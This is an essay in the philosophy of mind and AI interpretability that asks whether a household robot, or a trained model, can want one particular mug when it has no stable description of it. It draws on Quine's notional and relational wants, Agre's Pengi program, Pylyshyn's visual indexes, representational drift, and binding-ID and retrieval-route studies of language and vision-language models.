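# Can an AI system want a particular object that it represents under no stable description?

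## What it means to say that a machine wants a particular thing

People often explain what a machine does by saying what it wants, such as that the vacuum cleaner wants its charging dock, the game-playing agent wants the coin, or the robot wants that mug. Philosophers class wanting with believing, hoping and fearing, and for more than a century they have argued about how such a state, or a sentence that reports it, can be about one particular object. Most of that argument has been about people, who usually have several ways to describe a thing they want, whereas a machine may have no description of the thing that lasts from one moment to the next. Whether the machine can still want that particular thing is mainly a question for the philosophy of language and mind, but it also matters to anyone who builds robots or studies trained models.

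Ann points at her mug, mug A, on the kitchen counter, and a household robot sets off toward it. Mug B, beside it, is the same make, and neither has a mark to tell them apart. The robot's control program first codes A as "the object nearest the sink". When the robot reaches the counter, the program replaces that code with "the object ahead and left", and once the fingers close, with "what is in the gripper". The robot keeps no record of the pointing, and nothing in it encodes "Ann's mug". Each code fits A when the robot uses it but not throughout the task. Once the arm carries A away, for example, the object nearest the sink is B. The robot therefore lacks a stable description of A, meaning a condition that it associates with the mug, that only this mug meets, and that stays the same across the situations in which the robot acts on it.

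There are reasons both to accept and to reject the claim that the robot wants mug A. One reason to accept it is that the arm would follow A if A slid along the counter, but would keep its course if someone moved B. One reason to reject it is that if B had been Ann's mug and had stood where A stood, the robot would have gone through exactly the same internal states and come back with B. It is then hard to say what about the robot makes A the mug it wants.

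### Attitudes and their objects

Beliefs, desires and similar mental states are called propositional attitudes because, on the classical view, each relates a subject to a proposition, something true or false such as that it will rain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts them by direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, so it has truth conditions. The world should come to fit a desire, so a desire has a satisfaction condition, which is what would have to happen to fulfil it.

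To have an attitude about a mug, a system needs something inside it that stands for the mug. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) uses "representation" for an internal entity, such as a symbol or a pattern of activity, that stands for something in the world, its referent. Chalmers also warns that finding the representation is not enough to identify the attitude, since the same concepts can figure in a goal, a belief or a supposition. An engineer who found a representation of mug A active in the robot's memory would not know whether the robot was going to fetch A, steer around it, or do nothing.

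"The robot wants the mug" is awkward to analyse because a mug is not a proposition. It is usually read as short for "the robot wants to have the mug" or, for a robot on an errand, "wants to bring the mug". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), most theories likewise treat a desire for tea as a desire that one drink some tea. Grammar gives this reading some support. In "Physics needs some new computers soon", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs*, "soon" specifies when the department should get the computers, so the sentence seems to contain an unspoken "get" or "have". "The robot wants the mug by noon" works the same way. Verbs of searching work differently. In "Physics will shop for some new computers next year", "next year" can only specify when the shopping happens.

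Propositionalism is the general view that attitudes have propositional contents. Liefke (2024), in *Intensionality and Propositionalism*, reviews it, and Sinhababu (2015), in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, defends it, mainly because it makes for better psychological explanations. Opponents such as Paul Thagard and Michelle Montague allow a plain object to be the content of a desire. Ordinary speech supports them, and perhaps animal desires do too, since an owl that wants a vole may have no grasp of propositions. Yet the owl's desire still has a satisfaction condition, which naming the vole does not specify. Similarly, "wants mug A" does not specify whether the robot's gripper need only close on A or whether A must arrive. Reading it as "wants to bring mug A" settles that. Defenders of both views must still answer the harder question of why the object of the robot's want is A rather than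 B.

Ordinarily, if two names stand for one thing, either will do. Istanbul straddles two continents, and therefore so does Constantinople. This rule goes wrong in reports of attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but does not seem to believe that Clark Kent can, although Superman is Clark Kent. Her ignorance of the identity explains why she would not draw the conclusion herself, but not how a sound rule could lead from two truths to an apparent falsehood. "Want" behaves like "believe" here, but "need" does not. A thirsty person who takes H₂O for a rat poison may want water and not want H₂O, yet still needs H₂O, whatever he or she thinks about it. Similarly, if the errand cannot succeed without A, then the robot needs Ann's mug, however it codes the mug, but it does not follow so easily that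 the robot wants Ann's mug.

### A certain sloop, or any sloop

W. V. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, pointed out that "I want a sloop" can mean two things. There may be a certain sloop that the speaker wants. Or the speaker may be after "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Quine called the want for a certain sloop relational and the want for relief notional. Turning "want" into "wish that I have", he wrote the difference like this:

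Relational: ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)

Notional: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

The symbol ∃x means "there is something, x, such that". In the relational formula it stands outside the wish, so there must be a sloop that the wish is about. The notional formula puts it inside the wish, which could then exist in a world without boats. Ordinary English can also separate the two senses. Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes: Quine Revisited*, notes that adding "but no particular one" brings out the notional sense. Salmon's example in *Puzzles about Intensionality*, "Quine wishes he owned a sloop, but it is a lemon", strongly favours the relational sense because the pronoun "it" has to refer to an actual boat.

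A robot may act on a notional reading of a request that its owner meant relationally. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, gave requests such as "bring my cup" to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of an arm. The model treated "my cup" as "a cup". When the owner's object sat on a real table with two lookalikes, the model succeeded in 30% of selection trials, about the rate expected from guessing. Text-based methods reached only 40 to 45%. Success rose to 80% when the researchers matched the scene against a few photographs of the owner's object, tinted the matching object in the camera image, used a tracker to keep the tint on it from frame to frame, and rewrote the instruction to something like "the red cup".

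The description that picked out the cup in that case was a strange one, since the cup need not have been red. Photographs could also show differences between the lookalikes there, but they would show none between mugs A and B, so only the tracking could help Ann's robot.

Quine's formula for wanting a certain sloop has a difficulty, which he showed with a story about belief. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and suspects him of being a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, Bernard J. Ortcutt, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. He sincerely denies that Ortcutt is a spy, but the two are the same man. Whether Ralph believes this man is a spy depends on the guise under which he thinks of him. But the sentence "there is someone, x, such that Ralph believes that x is a spy" mentions no guise. It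 is supposed to hold of the man himself, however anyone picks him out, and Quine concluded that it makes no sense as it stands.

Quine solved this by letting belief relate three things instead of two, in this case Ralph, the attribute of being a spy, and Ortcutt. Ralph believes spyhood *of* Ortcutt, and this remains true whatever one calls Ortcutt. Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine denied that Ralph thereby contradicts himself, because it does not follow that he believes anyone to be both a spy and not a spy. Quine treats wishing the same way, so there can be a sloop *of* which I wish that I have it. Salmon thinks that Quine made the puzzle look harder than it is by worrying about Ralph's consistency. The question is about Ortcutt, and Ralph does believe him to be a spy, despite the denials.

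A robot could be in Ralph's position. Suppose its map still holds an old entry, "the thing that tipped over yesterday", with an instruction to keep clear of it, and that the thing was A. Under one code the robot has the goal of bringing A, and under another it has the goal of avoiding A. On Quine's three-place account, both reports are true. The original errand is simpler because its codes follow one another without conflict, but it is also more troublesome because the robot's guises expire, while Ralph's last. The puzzle still applies to the robot even though it has no language. Quine was willing to describe a mouse's fear of a cat with an English sentence, which he called unnatural but not wrong.

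### Three ways to draw the de re/de dicto line

The usual terms for this subject are *de re* ("about the thing") and *de dicto* ("about what is said"), but people have used them in different ways. In *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019), Michael Nelson separates syntactic, semantic and metaphysical versions of the distinction.

A report is syntactically de re if a pronoun or variable inside the clause after an attitude verb, such as "wants", gets its reference from an expression outside that clause. "Mug A is such that the robot wants to bring it" qualifies, but "The robot wants to bring mug A" does not, because the name is inside the clause.

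A report is semantically de re if replacing its name or description of the object with any other correct one would not change whether the report is true. Suppose Ann bought mug A in Lisbon. If mug A is such that the robot wants to bring it, then the mug Ann bought in Lisbon is such that the robot wants to bring it, even if the robot encodes nothing about Lisbon. The report "the robot wants to bring whatever is nearest the sink" is semantically de dicto, because replacing "whatever is nearest the sink" with "whatever Ann bought in Lisbon" describes a different errand, even if both phrases pick out mug A.

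In the metaphysical sense, an attribution is de re with respect to a thing if it directly attributes a property to that thing. Nelson imagines Sally, who has worked out on general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. Bill happens to be that person. Intuitively, Sally's belief gives Bill no property, whereas Brenda, who has watched him from her hotel room, plausibly does believe something of him. A robot still in its cupboard might likewise be instructed to bring whatever stands nearest the sink at noon. Mug A will be standing there, but the claim that mug A has the property of being something this robot wants to bring seems no truer than the corresponding claim about Sally and Bill. Ann's robot, which has mug A in front of its camera, seems more like Brenda.

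A report that is metaphysically de re must also be semantically de re, because if changing a name could change whether the report is true, its truth would depend on more than the object. We can infer much less from a report's sentence structure. Some followers of Russell hold that a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence. If they are right, we can replace "mug A" in "the robot wants to bring mug A" with another name for the same mug without changing whether the sentence is true, even though the sentence is syntactically de dicto.

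The reverse inference is also unsafe, because a failed substitution does not show that the subject has no relation to the object. Lois believes that Superman can fly because she has seen him do it, and her belief is surely about him even if "Clark" cannot replace "Superman" in the report. Crawford makes a similar complaint against Quine, arguing that the notional/relational distinction is not the same as the de dicto/de re one. So if "the robot wants Ann's mug" sounds false, that is not yet a reason to deny that the robot has a want about A.

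Philosophers still disagree about when wanting something under a description counts as wanting the object itself. Ernest Sosa was liberal about this. In one of his examples, a commanding officer says that he wants the shortest platoon member to go first tomorrow, but has no idea who that is. The captain knows that it is Smith and tells Smith, "The CO wants you to go first." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this sounds natural because Smith's going first would satisfy the officer's desire, which need not be about Smith. David Kaplan was stricter, and required among other things that the subject have a vivid name for the object.

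Philosophers can disagree about whether a driver looking for the exit in an unfamiliar car park is seeking a particular exit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on verbs like "look for", there is no exit that the driver is seeking. Crawford says of nearly the same case that the driver stands in a relation to a particular exit, the one the car park has, and merely does not know which part of the car park it is. The same disagreement can arise over "the object nearest the sink".

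### The question

The question is whether "mug A is such that the robot wants to bring it" can be true in the metaphysical sense, so that A itself is what the robot wants to bring, even though the robot represents A under no stable description. If it can, which facts make it true? It would not be enough that A is the mug whose delivery happens to satisfy the robot's want, since the same is true of Smith and the officer's want. A separate question is whether the answer also depends on the occasion on which someone makes the report.

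None of this depends on whether the robot is conscious. Galen Strawson holds that desire requires consciousness. If he is right and the robot is not conscious, it has no desire for A, but it also has none for B or for some mug or other, so his view doesn't distinguish these cases. Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of generalized attitudes, which a system can have without a mind. A thermostat, for example, can have the goal that the temperature is 70 degrees. "Want" and "goal" have that thin sense here and refer to a state that tends to produce behaviour that would bring about some outcome, given what the system represents.

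One may still doubt that the robot has wants even in the thin sense. That sense is close to the most widely held theory of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe challenged this theory with the example of a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault. His nerves dispose him to serve that way, but he does not want to double-fault. The theory may therefore wrongly count some states as desires, including some of the robot's. That would be a reason to deny that the robot wants to bring anything. Even if we grant that it wants to bring a mug, we still have to ask whether there is a particular mug it wants to bring.

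## Ways in which a representation can lack a stable description

Whether there is a particular mug that Ann's robot wants may depend on how its codes lack a stable description. A code may have a description that fits more than one thing, a description that doesn't last, or no description at all. An argument about one of these cases may not apply to the others.

### Four cases

A description may hold only relative to the agent's present situation. "The object ahead and left" fits mug A from where the robot now stands, but it might fit the kettle if the robot turned round. Ann's robot is an example of this, and so is the code "what is in the gripper". The robot's first code, "the object nearest the sink", does not mention the robot and would pick out the same mug for any robot in the kitchen, but it goes out of date when somebody rearranges the mugs.

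A system may also have no description at all, only an index, which is an internal pointer that tracks an object without encoding its properties. Someone who keeps a finger on one of three upturned cups can find that cup again without knowing anything that sets it apart. None of the codes listed for the robot is an index, but the arm follows A when A slides along the counter, so something must connect one "ahead and left" with the next. The robot has an index underlying its descriptions if this connection comes from a tracker locked on to a patch of the camera image, but not if the program searches the scene again every half-second for a mug in roughly the right place.

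In other systems, one description of the object replaces another, and none of them lasts. The mug robot is an example, and it stores no record that its codes describe the same mug. A person who thinks of "the mug by the sink" and then of "the mug in my hand" would normally also believe that these are the same mug.

Finally, a description may be false of the object or may fit more than one. In *The Empirical Case for Bare Demonstratives in Vision*, Pylyshyn recounts experiments in which Anne Treisman and her colleagues kept people busy naming digits in the middle of a display. The participants often reported a red X and a green O when the display had contained a green X and a red O. They had seen an X, but "the red X" was true of nothing on the screen. Frogs illustrate the second problem. A frog strikes at small dark things that move, and Moore and Israel (1986) say in *Knowledge Representation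 and Natural-Language Semantics* that when two flies are around, it strikes at a point between them. The mug robot avoids both problems as long as the errand goes to plan, because each code fits A alone at the time of use. It would have one of these problems if the program failed to update and still used "the object nearest the sink" with A in the gripper.

### Vehicle, description and referent

"Unstable" can also apply to different parts of a representation. Suppose the program copies "the object nearest the sink" from one memory address to another and deletes the original. This changes the vehicle, the physical pattern that carries the representation, but not the description or the referent. If the program switches to "the object ahead and left", the vehicle and the description both change, while the referent stays the same if the robot has a want about A at all. If the program leaves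 the old code in memory while the arm carries A away, the vehicle and the description stay the same, but the description now fits mug B instead of A.

The best evidence that a vehicle can change on its own comes from neuroscience. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) tracked neurons in mice for a month. The mice had already learned to run a virtual T-shaped maze, where a cue at the start indicated which way to turn, and their performance stayed about the same. Many of the neurons fired at particular places in the maze. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) report in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* that 60% of the neurons with strong place preferences changed them within two weeks, and 80% within the month. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

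Rule and colleagues tested whether the mouse's position could still be decoded from the neurons' activity. On any one day, a weighted sum of that activity gave the position with an average error of 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. Weights fitted on one day became less accurate on more distant days. A single set of weights fitted to many days was more accurate than it would have been if the drift were random, but less accurate than weights fitted separately to each day. The researchers estimated that a downstream area could compensate for the drift by changing its weights by roughly 12 to 25% between sessions.

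A little geometry shows how this is possible. Let z be the list of firing rates when the mouse is at some place, and let w be the weights with which a downstream neuron adds them up, so that its reading is w·z. If the whole code rotates, z becomes Rz. A downstream neuron whose weights rotate in step gets the same reading as before:

(Rw)·(Rz) = w·z

The rotation also preserves the similarities between activity patterns. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) concludes more generally that the single-neuron code can reorganise completely while behaviour stays the same.

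The neurons that respond most to something can also change while a language model is being trained. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, took 169 elements of the Python programming language, such as the keyword "for", and identified the 5% of neurons that responded most to each at successive points in training. In the 16 cases that could be tested, the model's predictions had largely stopped improving after 4% of the training, but all 169 sets of neurons were still changing at the end. Removing an element's current set damaged the predictions, while removing the neurons that had been in its set at the 4% mark did no more damage than expected from removing random neurons. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information out of the activations, could still detect the elements almost perfectly.

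Drift is not universal. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) cites work on the visual cortex of mice in which responses to moving gratings held steady for weeks while responses to natural films changed considerably. Some apparent drift may also come from the neurons receiving partly different input, since *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of it to changes in how animals look at a scene. Moreover, neither a position in a maze nor a Python keyword is a particular object like a mug. The drift studies support only the fairly modest claim that a change of vehicle is not by itself a reason to think that the referent has changed. They do not address the robot's case, in which the vehicles change because the descriptions do.

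### Pengi and the bee it is attacking

Pengi is a program whose descriptions stay the same while the objects that fit them change. Agre and Chapman (1987) built it to show that a program could appear to plan its actions without an explicit model of its world. Pengi plays the video game Pengo, in which the player steers a penguin through a field of ice cubes while bees hunt it. A bee can sting the penguin or kick an ice cube at it, and the penguin can only fight back by kicking ice cubes at the bees.

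A conventional program of the time would have given each bee a name, such as BEE-34 or BEE-35, and kept a file on it. Pengi uses what Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls deictic representation, from the Greek for "pointing". It registers things by their relation to the agent and by their role in what the agent is currently doing. One such entity is the-bee-I-am-attacking. The hyphenated phrase is the theorist's label, and no such string occurs inside the program. Pengi's central system consists of logic gates and has almost no memory. It works with a visual system that has six markers, each of which can rest on an object on the screen and move along with it. An attack goes like this:

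1. On the first cycle of the game, marker 0 goes to the penguin, where it remains.
2. Marker 1 rests on the current bee, the one that the penguin is attacking or running away from.
3. Marker 2 hops among the moving things near the penguin. Whenever it lands on a bee that is closer to the penguin than the current one, marker 1 jumps to that bee, and marker 2 goes back to searching.
4. Marker 3 hops among the nearby ice cubes until it finds one that is standing still, has a clear path to the bee, and is not about to be reached by the bee first.
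5. The penguin lines up with the ice cube, moves up to it and kicks.

The circuits keep checking all these conditions, so Pengi can abandon an attack halfway and resume it later. Agre says it plays slightly better than he does.

Suppose marker 1 jumps from one bee to another. The new bee is now the-bee-I-am-attacking and the same circuits act on it, but nothing in Pengi records that it is a different bee. Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, use a very similar game to illustrate how little computation such a switch takes. A computer stores the label "the-bee-chasing-me" and, in the next memory cell, the address where bee A's properties begin. When bee B takes the lead, the computer only has to overwrite that one cell with bee B's address.

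Agre left objective identity out on purpose. If Pengi should treat BEE-34 and BEE-35 alike, giving them different names only creates the work of carrying over what it can do about one bee to the other. Names also take work to maintain. It takes some effort to establish that the newspaper on the kitchen table tonight is the one that was there this morning, and it rarely matters. Agre kept three identical green mugs in his office, and he could pick out the one he was drinking from only because he kept it on a coaster to his left, reached for it there and put it back there.

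An agent that represents things this way can fail to notice that one object fills two roles. Agre once put his coffee mug on a newspaper to keep the paper from blowing away. A little later he picked up the mug to drink, and the newspaper began to blow away. He had not connected the cup he was drinking from with his paperweight, somewhat as Quine's Ralph did not connect the man in the brown hat with the man at the beach.

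Pengi's want for the bee it is attacking looks more like Quine's notional want, for which any sloop will do, than a want for that particular bee. Marker 1 follows the bee around the screen, so Pengi stands in a relation to it and not to the others. But Pengi gives the bee up as soon as a closer one comes along, and killing either would serve its purpose. The mug robot differs in that its arm keeps following A and ignores B's movements. If it switched to B whenever B came closer, its want would look like Pengi's. Pengi also had an easier job than a robot with a camera, because its makers simulated early vision by taking the positions of things from the game's own data. The program never had to work out from an image which bee was which.

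### What a representation can leave out

The label "the-bee-I-am-attacking" contains an "I", but an agent may not need anything inside it that stands for itself. The philosopher John Perry argued for this in *Thought without Representation* (1986), using an example in which he sees a cup of coffee and reaches for it. How he has to move his arm depends on where the cup is in relation to him, yet he is not in his own field of vision, and no part of his visual experience stands for him. He can still reach the cup because his arm and eyes always belong to the same person, so his thought does not need to represent that connection.

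Perry gave a similar account of talk about the weather. He described people who never leave a place called Z-land and never hear about the weather anywhere else. They say "it is raining" without any idea that rain can fall in one place and not another. What they say is still true or false according to the weather in Z-land, because they say it in response to that weather and put up their umbrellas in that weather. Perry called Z-land an unarticulated constituent of what they say. In the same way, the mug robot can represent the mug as "ahead and left" without a symbol for itself. If one program controlled arms in two kitchens, it would need some way to represent which arm the directions were relative to.

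In Perry's examples of unarticulated constituents, the thing left out does not vary. The Z-landers, for instance, have only one place to talk about. The robot has two mugs in front of it, so something must determine that it wants A rather than B. Treating mug A as another unarticulated constituent therefore does not explain how the robot can want A without representing it as A.

Moore and Israel imagine two frogs, Kermit and Prince, in different ponds. Kermit has a fly called Henry to his right, and Prince has a fly called Dick to his. Both frogs are in the same type of state, which makes them turn their heads and flick their tongues. In Moore and Israel's terminology, the two states have the same meaning but different contents. The meaning is the rule that, for any frog *a*, any place and time *l*, and any object *o* whose movement causes the pattern on *a*'s eyes, the state carries the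 information that *o* is flying to the right of *a* at *l*. The circumstances supply *a*, *l* and *o*. Kermit's state is therefore about Henry, although nothing inside Kermit distinguishes Henry from Dick.

They also argue that a frog could not use a representation that had the same content in all circumstances. If Kermit had a state that always meant that Henry was at a certain longitude and latitude at 10.30 a.m. on 31 May 1986, it would not help Kermit turn his head the right way. If this is right, any system that reaches for things needs some representation relative to itself, and the robot's use of "ahead and left" is not a defect.

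I think it is harder to get from here to a want for a particular thing. Moore and Israel assume that the state is about the fly that causes it, which a critic could dispute. They also assume that the frogs are hungry. Even if Kermit's information is about Henry, he presumably just wants food, and Dick would have done just as well.

### Visual indexes

An objector asked Agre what Pengi would do if it had to keep track of one particular bee, perhaps an especially dangerous one. He replied that naming the bee would be easy compared with keeping track of the right one, and that anyone who tries to follow an arbitrary monster in a video game will find it next to impossible. People manage in daily life because they can mark an object or put it in a special place, and because things that look alike are usually interchangeable. Ann's errand is awkward for this reply, since mugs A and B look alike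 but Ann does not regard them as interchangeable.

People are in fact rather good at following one of several identical things, at least for a few seconds. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn explains this with visual indexes, which he also calls FINSTs. He compares them to a bare "this", as opposed to "this brown dog", which describes what it picks out. His theoretical argument is that vision takes in a scene bit by bit, and so needs to know which object each new piece of information belongs to. Suppose that it has already registered something with property P and now notices that the same thing has property Q. If it had only descriptions, it would have to retrieve the old one and add an identity:

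P(x) ∧ Q(y) ∧ x = y

With an index *a* on the object, it can simply add Q(*a*).

The experimental evidence comes from multiple-object tracking, a task that Pylyshyn and Ron Storm introduced in 1988. A screen shows 12 to 24 identical items, such as dots or plus signs. A few flash briefly to mark them as targets, and then all the items move unpredictably. After about ten seconds one item flashes, and the viewer has to say whether it was a target. People can track up to five targets.

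The targets look the same as the other items, so the only description that fits just one of them at any moment is its location. Viewers could store each target's location, then turn to the targets one by one, each time looking for the item nearest the stored location. Pylyshyn calculated that, given the speed and spacing of the items and some assumptions about how fast attention moves, this method would very often pick the wrong item. He concluded that viewers track the items as individuals and not by any description. But his calculation counts only against updating the locations one at a time, and doesn't apply to a visual system that updates four or five in parallel.

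Viewers can keep track of targets that briefly disappear, as long as the targets seem to pass behind something. Pylyshyn and Brian Scholl had items vanish gradually along one edge and reappear from behind another. Viewers tracked these items just as well, even when the obstacle was invisible. They did much worse when the items vanished and reappeared suddenly, or when the items slowly shrank away and then grew back at the spot where they would have emerged from behind the obstacle. An index therefore seems to depend on the kind of continuity that physical objects usually have.

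A robot with an index on mug A would much more plausibly be related to A itself than one with only a series of descriptions. Gareth Evans gave tracking an important place in his account of thought about particular objects, and language models may have something comparable to an index in their "binding IDs", internal tags that link an attribute to the thing that has it. But on Pylyshyn's view, something counts as the same visual object from one moment to the next only because the index stays with it. If someone swapped the mugs so smoothly that the tracker slid from A to B, there would be no error by that standard, though the robot would bring Ann the wrong mug. Pylyshyn also accepts that vision cannot in general recognise an object again without some description of it. Once the robot has left the kitchen and come back, it needs a description that fits A and not B, and its camera cannot provide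 one.

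## How current models keep track of objects and goals

Researchers have to look for the codes inside a trained model because, unlike Pengi's, they were not chosen by programmers. Much of what researchers have found concerns language models. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, called activations, and reworks these numbers in a few dozen layers before it predicts the next token. Researchers test what some activations do by patching, which means copying them from a run on one text into a run on another and seeing whether the answer changes.

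### Binding IDs

Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a language model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that the model attaches one marker, called a binding ID, to the activations for both "Alice" and "France", and a different one to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the country with the same marker as Bob. The markers encode no information about the people or countries themselves.

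The simplest way to attach a marker would be to add it. The activations for a name *e* and a country *a* in pair number *k* would then be:

name: f(e) + b(k)

country: g(a) + c(k)

Here f(e) and g(a) depend only on the word, while b(k) and c(k) are the markers and depend only on the pair. By averaging over many texts, the researchers estimated the difference between the first two name markers, Δ = b(1) − b(0). Adding this difference to Alice, who is in pair 0, should give her Bob's marker:

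f(Alice) + b(0) + Δ = f(Alice) + b(1)

Adding the difference between Bob's marker and Alice's to Alice's representation should give her Bob's marker, and subtracting it from Bob's should give him Alice's. LLaMA-30B should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and it nearly always did. Measured against the original text, its accuracy fell from at least 99% to 1% or less. Swapping the countries' markers instead reduced it to 3% or less. Swapping both kinds of marker, so that the right people and countries matched again, restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

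The markers also work outside the task they come from. In texts with three people and three countries, the researchers replaced the markers with ones taken from a task about coloured shapes. The model then answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 88% for markers from the original task and 33% for guessing. The effect was stronger in larger models. In one question-answering task, however, the model connected things in another way.

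Binding IDs do much the same job as Pylyshyn's visual indexes, but they connect the activations for one word to the activations for another rather than connecting a viewer to an object on a screen. A model can make these connections for the name "Alice" even if Alice doesn't exist. Binding IDs can therefore explain how a model keeps two people in a text apart, but not what would make its representation of Alice refer to anyone.

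The markers are also probably less bare than they first seemed. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama 2 texts about seven boxes, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and so on. They found a direction in the activations for the boxes that follows the order of mention. When they moved the activations for Box Z one step in that direction, the model answered that Box Z contains the stone. Two steps gave the map. The steps were not perfectly even, and in this text a third step gave the map again. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also reports an arrangement of facts inside language models that depends on the order in which a text states them, not on what the words mean.

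"The first one mentioned" is a description, although it holds only relative to a text. But markers can be assigned in order without being used to describe that order. A cloakroom attendant who hands out numbered tickets as people arrive uses ticket 2 only to find the coat with the same number, and doesn't need to think of it as the coat of the second person to arrive. One of Feng and Steinhardt's experiments suggests that binding IDs work the same way. They changed the information about where each name stood in the text, so that the two names in effect swapped positions, and left the other activations alone. The model's answers hardly changed. Once the model has attached the markers, it seems to match them without checking which name came first.

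### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

When a text has only two or three pairs, a model can usually find the answer from the pair's position in the list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists and found that models combine position with two other ways of retrieving an item. They illustrate the difference between the three with two short texts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Without patching, the model answers "tea" to the first and "pie" to the second.

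The researchers then copied the activations of the last token from the second run into the first, at a layer just before the model fetches its answer. The new answer depends on what those activations carry:

| Route | What the copied activations carry | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the number of the pair, here the second | jam |
| Lexical | the name in the question, Ann | ale |
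| Reflexive | a pointer to the answer, "pie" | pie |

A language model needs the seemingly roundabout reflexive route because it reads from left to right. By the time it reaches "tea" in "Tim loves tea", it has already computed the activations for "Tim", so it cannot store "tea" there. To answer who loves tea, it has to go from "tea" to a pointer to "Tim" and then follow the pointer.

Patching in a pointer to "pie" or the answer "pie" itself would have the same result here. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text does not mention. The patched model did not answer "cod". It did when they copied the activations from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer. So they had copied a pointer at the earlier layer, and the first text contained nothing for it to point to.

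Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two kinds of task, and two of the models on ten kinds. In lists of 20 groups, the positional route almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle groups, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of one small model, Gemma 2 2B. Many of that model's other answers came from groups near the one that the position indicated, so its information about position was approximate. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated this experiment on the same model and also found that the positional account works well at the ends of a list and poorly in the middle.

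The researchers summed the three routes in a formula for the score that the model gives to the item in group *i*:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

The first term is a bell curve centred on *p*, the group that the positional route indicates, and its width σ is greatest towards the middle of the list. Each bracket equals 1 for the group that the lexical route (*l*) or the reflexive route (*r*) indicates, and 0 for all others. The weights w₂ and w₃ vary with the place in the list. The formula's predictions were 95% similar to the model's probabilities, compared with 44% for position alone and about 50% for treating all groups as equally likely. These percentages measure how closely two sets of probabilities match, not how many answers the formula predicted correctly.

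The mug robot's codes follow one another, whereas these models have several codes for the same item at once. In ordinary text, these codes all pick out the same item, and only patching makes them pick out different ones. The mix of routes also varies. When the researchers put long stretches of filler between the groups, the lexical route became weaker and the positional route less precise, and *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) notes that a single model may use different routes for different texts. If such a model has a stable way of singling out an item, it would have to be the combination of routes rather than any single route.

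These experiments do not cover Ann's case, because every item in a list was different. The pointer to "pie" came from a text about another pie, but it worked in the first text because that text contained the word "pie". If Ann and Joe each had a mug, a pointer that finds its target by the word "mug" would fit both. The positional and lexical routes could still tell the mugs apart, but only by their place in the text or by their owners.

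### Objects in pictures

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, cuts a picture into patches and processes them together with the words. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied the activations of one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed it a picture of six objects and a caption that described five of them, and the model had to describe the sixth. At the last token of the caption, the activations in the middle layers varied mainly with the sixth object's position. Its colour and shape only became prominent a few layers later. The model apparently first works out the object's position and then uses it to look up the object's features. The researchers call the model's code for the position a position ID.

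The researchers tested this by swapping position IDs. Each picture had four objects in a two-by-two grid, all with different shapes and colours, and the model had to complete a sentence about the colour of, say, the square. The researchers calculated the average difference between the activations for two places in the grid, then added it to the patches of one object and subtracted it from those of the other, in the layers where the model looks up features. The model then gave the colour of the other object, with an efficacy of 93 to 99% depending on which two places they swapped. The swap worked much less well when they made it only in earlier layers.

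Assouel and colleagues compare position IDs with Pylyshyn's visual indexes. Both single out an object without encoding what it looks like, but a position ID encodes where the object is, which makes it closer to the stored locations that Pylyshyn argued against. The pictures in the study were still, but if objects A and B swapped places between two pictures, A's old position ID would now pick out B.

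The position IDs were also weaker when the objects shared colours and shapes. With nine objects, the model described the missing one correctly 99% of the time if all the objects looked different, but 89% if they shared features. With sixteen objects, the figures were 79% and 59%. The researchers recovered about half of the lost accuracy by copying position activations from pictures with more varied objects into the runs with shared features. An index that ignored appearance should work equally well for lookalikes. Position IDs may therefore be weakest when a robot sees two identical mugs and most needs the IDs to tell them apart.

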